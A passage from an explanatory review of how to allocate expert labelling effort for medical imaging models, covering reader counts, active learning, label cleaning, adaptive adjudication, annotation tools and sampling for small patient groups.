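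Its only medical test with a reported improvement was on the skin lesions, where the performance gap between lighter and darker skin fell from 19.6 points to 6.7. Each of these images has outlines from several annotators but no agreed correct one, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model now outlines every lesion in the style the researchers chose as the reference.

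## Where should limited expert time be spent?

A project that can pay for 3,000 readings could have one reader label 3,000 cases or three readers label the same 1,000. The first option is usually better for training a model, and the second is usually better for testing one.

### More cases or more readers?

By the sample-size formula given earlier, if a share e of the labels is wrong at random, each label is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a perfectly accurate one for training. Suppose each reader errs independently on 15% of cases:

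| | 3,000 cases, one reader | 1,000 cases, three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 15% | 6.1% |
| Value of each label | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Value per reading | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Equivalent number of perfect labels | 1,470 | 772 |

This result holds even when readers are less accurate. Under the same formula, a majority vote of three readers is worth ((3 − (1 − 2e)²)/2)² single labels. That is 1.6 labels when readers err on 15% of cases and at most 2.25, which is still fewer than the three readings it requires.

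The calculation assumes that new cases cost nothing to obtain. If finding and preparing a new scan costs at least as much as 2.5 readings, it is better to spend the money on three readers per case. For a rare disease, there may be no new cases available.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that with a large budget and plentiful cases, one label per case is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. Their experiments on everyday photographs supported this even with much less accurate annotators, but the result depended on the training method. In one test, only a fifth of the simulated annotators were reliable and the rest guessed. The Dawid-Skene method did better with up to five labels per image, because overlapping labels showed which annotators were guessing. Khetan and colleagues' own method needed no overlap because it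 compared each annotator with the model's predictions.

Some evidence from medical imaging supports spreading labels widely. In *Accurate segmentation of neonatal brain MRI with deep learning*, models trained on a third of the slices from three times as many brains consistently outperformed models trained on every slice, although the total number of outlined slices was the same. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) tested the Vietnamese chest X-rays and another collection, and found that the choice between labelling more images once and fewer images repeatedly mattered noticeably only when the labelling budget was small.

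Reading each case more than once can help when readers tend to err in one direction. In the earlier example of readers who miss 30% of pneumonias but raise no false alarms, the model predicts pneumonia only when the true probability is above 71%, however many single readings it learns from. If three readers miss cases independently and the project labels a case as pneumonia when any of them marks it, they miss only 2.7% of pneumonias and the threshold falls to 51%. But if all three miss the same faint pneumonias, the extra readings don't help, and the money would be better spent on CT scans or a reader with different training.

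Adding cases to a test set reduces the margin of error but doesn't correct the bias caused by wrong labels. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients and its errors are independent of the readers' errors. It would appear to be 81.5% accurate on 3,000 singly labelled cases, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points, and 89.5% accurate on 1,000 cases labelled by a three-reader majority, with a margin of 1.9 points. Both figures are too low, but the second is much closer to 95%.

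A developer who knew that readers err on 15% of cases could correct either figure, but single readings give little information about the error rate. Disagreement between two readers gives more, since two readers with that error rate would disagree on 25.5% of cases if their errors were independent. A sensible compromise for training data is therefore to label most cases once and a few hundred random cases twice, to estimate how noisy the labels are.

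Subjective judgements may need far more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used non-medical data to calculate how many raters per item are needed to compare models reliably. In one data set, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the calculation accounted for each rater's habits across items. Few medical projects could pay for even 40 raters per item.

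### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, a model's predictions determine which cases experts label next. The experts label a small first set, the developer trains a model on it, and the model scores the unlabelled cases. The experts then label a batch of the cases with the least certain scores, such as an X-ray given a 52% chance of pneumonia, and the cycle repeats. In theory, labelling that X-ray improves the model more than labelling one it already scores at 99%.

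Kim and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the retinal photographs for their eight batches of 50. The first chose images at random, and the second chose those on which the model's average confidence was lowest. The third combined 35 low-confidence images with 15 random ones in each batch. The fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and favoured images on which its confidence was low and its answers varied. The table gives the average precision of the resulting models, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more lesions with fewer false alarms.

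| Images labelled | Random | Lowest confidence | Hybrid | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 481 (all) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Random selection was clearly best for the first batch, probably because a model trained on only 81 images estimates its own uncertainty poorly. Kim and colleagues recommend starting with random selection and switching to the hybrid method or Monte Carlo dropout once the model has improved.

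The evidence for switching is weak. The hybrid's lead over random choice at 431 images was not statistically significant over three repetitions. By then each method had used all but 50 of the available images, so any two training sets had at least 381 images in common. Even if the lead was real, the hybrid saved only the last 50 labels, about 10% of the total. Active learning could help more with a larger pool, but a hospital with time for only a few batches can't count on large savings.

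### Rechecking the labels most likely to be wrong

Active label cleaning applies a similar idea to cases that already have labels. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, set out this procedure:

1. Train a model on the existing labels.
2. Give each case a priority, which is high if the model confidently disagrees with the label.
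3. Starting at the top of the list, show each case to one annotator after another until one answer has the most votes, counting the original label as a vote.
4. Rank the remaining cases again, after retraining the model if useful, and continue until the budget runs out.

For a case with one label, the priority is:

priority = −ln(model's probability for the recorded label) − entropy of the model's probabilities

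Entropy measures the model's uncertainty and is highest when all answers are equally likely. For four films labelled "no pneumonia", the calculation gives:

| Model's probability of pneumonia | Disagreement with label | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | −0.22 |

Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that one film's label is wrong and a 95% chance that another's is. Active learning would choose the 50% film first, because the model is less certain about it. Label cleaning starts with the 95% film, because its label is probably wrong and annotators are likely to agree on the correction. Confirming a correct label takes only one new reading, but outvoting a wrong one takes at least two. Ambiguous films can take many more, so label cleaning leaves them until later.

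Bernhardt and colleagues tested using a model to choose which labels to recheck. Their 26,684 chest X-rays had both report-derived labels and later labels from radiologists, which they treated as correct. About 12.6% of the starting labels were wrong. Reaching 90% correct labels took a third as many new readings with their basic model as with random checking. The abstract gives a saving of "up to 4 ×" in realistic conditions.

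The experiment used simulated annotators instead of radiologists. They were always right on clear films and right about two-thirds of the time on doubtful ones. More than a third of the wrong labels were also artificial, because the researchers had flipped 10% of the labels on films with possible signs of pneumonia. The target was modest too, since 87.4% of the labels were already correct. The saving is plausible, but it would be smaller if real annotators repeated the original errors.

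The researchers compared their label-cleaning ranking with a standard active-learning score on everyday photographs. Both raised the trained model's accuracy from 64% to about 68%, but using the active-learning score corrected far fewer labels. Label cleaning therefore has its clearest advantage when the labels themselves matter, as in a test set.

Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before spending expert time on the training labels. In one experiment, 40% of the test labels were wrong but plausible. Measured against those labels, a model with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%, while a worse model, with a true accuracy of 65.8%, scored 46.5%. Relabelling the top-ranked 10% of the test images made the two scores almost equal, and relabelling 20% put the better model ahead by 0.6 percentage points.

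Cleaning can also favour one model if that model is used to choose which test labels to recheck, because annotators then correct only the errors it flags. The researchers advise training a separate model on the test set to choose them. No such model can find errors that follow a consistent pattern it has learned. For example, if software labels every report containing "no consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as pneumonia, the model may learn to make the same error.

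Deleting suspicious cases takes less expert time than rechecking them, but it is riskier. When Dakka and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on photographs of cats and dogs, deleting the images their method flagged raised accuracy from 63% to 95%. Few such photographs are ambiguous, but the children's chest X-rays that the method flagged were also hard for a radiologist, so deleting them would remove difficult patients from the dataset.

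Merlin Plus used a related rule, sending radiologists the tumour outlines that software had adjusted most. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) combines the two approaches by deciding at each step whether to collect another label for an old case or a first label for a new one, depending on which it estimates would help more.

### Asking another expert only when needed

The simplest approach is to ask a third reader only when the first two disagree. This produces the same labels as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If each reader errs on 15% of cases, the first two disagree on 25.5%, so each case takes an average of 2.26 readings instead of 3.

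Bary and colleagues go further with a method that estimates each expert's accuracy as the work proceeds. It starts with two experts and calculates the probability that the leading answer is right, giving more weight to the more accurate expert. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, it adds another expert.

With equally good readers and a threshold of 95%, this amounts to stopping when one answer is two votes ahead:

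| Rule | Average readings per case | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always three readers | 3 | 93.9% |
| Third reader only for disagreements | 2.26 | 93.9% |
| Stop when one answer leads by two | 2.7 | 97.0% |
| Always five readers | 5 | 97.3% |

The table assumes independent errors and, for the two-vote rule, an unlimited supply of readers. The two-vote rule is nearly as accurate as using five readers and takes little more than half the work. But for training, each reading under this rule is worth 0.33 of a perfect label, compared with 0.49 for single readings, so the rule is most useful for test sets.

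Bary and colleagues report savings of up to 50%. A fixed panel needed 12 people per tweet to label the sentiment of tweets about the weather with 88% accuracy, while the adaptive method needed 6 on average. None of the annotators were clinicians. Online workers labelled the tweets and some music clips, and six neural networks stood in for experts on images of brain tumours. Always choosing the experts who seemed best also gave most of the work to a few of them, which would be hard to arrange in a hospital.

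The method would stop too soon on cases that mislead everyone, such as diseased teeth that look healthy on a flat X-ray. Experts may never agree on other cases because the image doesn't contain the answer. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) argues that software should call on a clinician only if a correction is likely to improve the result, and that a model's confidence is a poor guide to this in rare cases.

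### What better tools save

Better software can reduce the time per label, but how much depends heavily on what it is compared with. IMVS is a tool for outlining organs and tumours on CT and MRI scans. The annotator corrects one slice with a few scribbles, a small network learns from the correction, and another network extends the outline to as many as 17 neighbouring slices.

Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026), in *IMVS*, timed nine residents, doctors still in specialist training, on scans from eight collections. They report that IMVS was 22.3 times faster than drawing every slice from scratch, but 14.4 times faster than copying each outline to the next slice and editing it, which is how a proficient annotator would work. The table gives minutes per scan, with nnInteractive, an existing AI tool, for comparison:

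| Structure | From scratch | Copy and edit | nnInteractive | IMVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 55.3 | 35.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Prostate | 8.5 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Liver vessels | 96.3 | 61.9 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| One scan from each collection | 373.5 | 240.9 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| The same, without liver vessels | 277.2 | 179.0 | 13.5 | 12.4 |

The headline figures match the totals that exclude liver vessels, the hardest task. With all eight collections included, IMVS was 16.2 times faster than drawing from scratch and 10.4 times faster than copying and editing. It was only about 6% faster than nnInteractive, so any project using a good modern tool can get most of the gain. The residents stopped when an outline looked satisfactory, and senior radiologists might have wanted more corrections. The researchers also trained the system with simulated scribbles and used them for some automatic measurements,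 which are a weaker guide to real use than the residents' times.

A simpler tool can prevent errors as well as save time. *A Frame-Level View and Image-Quality Annotation Tool for Fetal Echocardiography* (Azzam, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied labels for ultrasound videos of unborn babies' hearts. Cardiologists had watched the videos in one program and typed frame numbers into a spreadsheet. Of 1,746 files, 6.2% had serious entry errors, such as two conflicting labels for the same frames. The rate was 10.9% in scans of babies with heart disease and 3.4% in normal scans, so typing mistakes can be more common in the patients who matter most.

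The new tool records labels directly on the video, which makes these errors impossible. Six medical students labelled 1.77 times as many frames per minute with it as with a spreadsheet. Nobody recorded the cardiologists' time, and each student labelled only two normal scans, so it is unknown how much time the tool saves experts on difficult cases.

Accepting a less exact label can save more expert time than new software. In *EAUWSeg* (2025), a dermatologist took 55 seconds to outline a skin lesion precisely and 10 seconds to bound it with rough polygons, and a model could still learn from the polygons. The timings come from one doctor and 20 images.

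Suggested labels don't always save time. Kim and colleagues had their two ophthalmologists label 36 photographs, split into two groups. One doctor worked from the model's suggestions and the other worked unaided, and they swapped roles for the second group. Labeling time did not differ significantly, but the doctors marked more lesions, mostly microaneurysms, when they had suggestions. Kim and colleagues interpret this as better detection. However, these images had no independent reference to check the labels against, so some of the extra marks could be false suggestions that the doctors accepted.

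### Reserving time for small groups

Labelling only the examples a model is least certain about can miss groups that it confidently misclassifies. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tested this on text. When the first labelled examples of hate speech left out some subgroups, choosing uncertain comments found fewer examples from those subgroups than choosing at random. The model had confidently classified the missed examples as harmless. On news articles, where the categories were easier to separate, almost every method found the missing subgroup.

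*Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) found a similar problem with brain scans in which researchers had made one group's anatomy harder to outline. Choosing scans by overall uncertainty tended to add cases from the easier group and was often the worst method for both accuracy and fairness. Random choice usually gave the best accuracy but left a large gap between the groups. Measuring uncertainty more locally and giving extra weight to the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap.

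Choosing labels by their average benefit can also neglect a small group. Suppose 90% of patients are in group A and 10% are in group B. A thousand more labels from A would lower the error rate in A from 10% to 9%, while a thousand more from B would lower the error rate in B from 25% to 18%. The average error rate across all patients would fall by 0.9 percentage points with the labels from A and by 0.7 with those from B. Minimizing the average error rate would therefore mean labeling A, although the reduction within B would be seven times as large.

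Collecting more training data from a group doesn't always make a model work as well for that group as for others. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024), models trained with ordinary sampling did better on the same ethnic group and the same sex, whatever their shares of the training data. A project first needs to know where its model fails and why, which requires accurate labels for test data from each group.

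A random test set may contain too few patients from a small group to show whether a model's sensitivity differs between groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of them have the disease, a random sample of 800 patients will include about four diseased patients from that group. The project could instead choose 100 patients with the disease and 100 without from each of four groups. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in each group, which is small enough to reveal a large gap between groups but not a small one.

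Under the assumptions of the earlier lung-scan budget, three readings of these 800 cases would take 140 hours, and settling the disagreements another 20. The same 160 hours would produce about 2,700 single training labels. Adding them to 10,000 existing ones would reduce the chance error in training by roughly 11%. The adjudicated sample is likely to be more useful, because it can reveal a group in which the model performs poorly and help set the decision threshold correctly. Setting the threshold correctly made a large difference in the mammogram experiment.

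The sample needs to include patients whose records don't show the disease, or it will leave out the cases that doctors missed. Suppose 5,000 patients in one group are labelled "healthy" but 2% of them, or 100 patients, are ill. A random 100 of the 5,000 would include only about two of them. A model can find more by flagging suspicious "healthy" labels, as in label cleaning, but only if it can recognise the disease in that group. Part of the sample still needs to be random to estimate how many cases the model misses.
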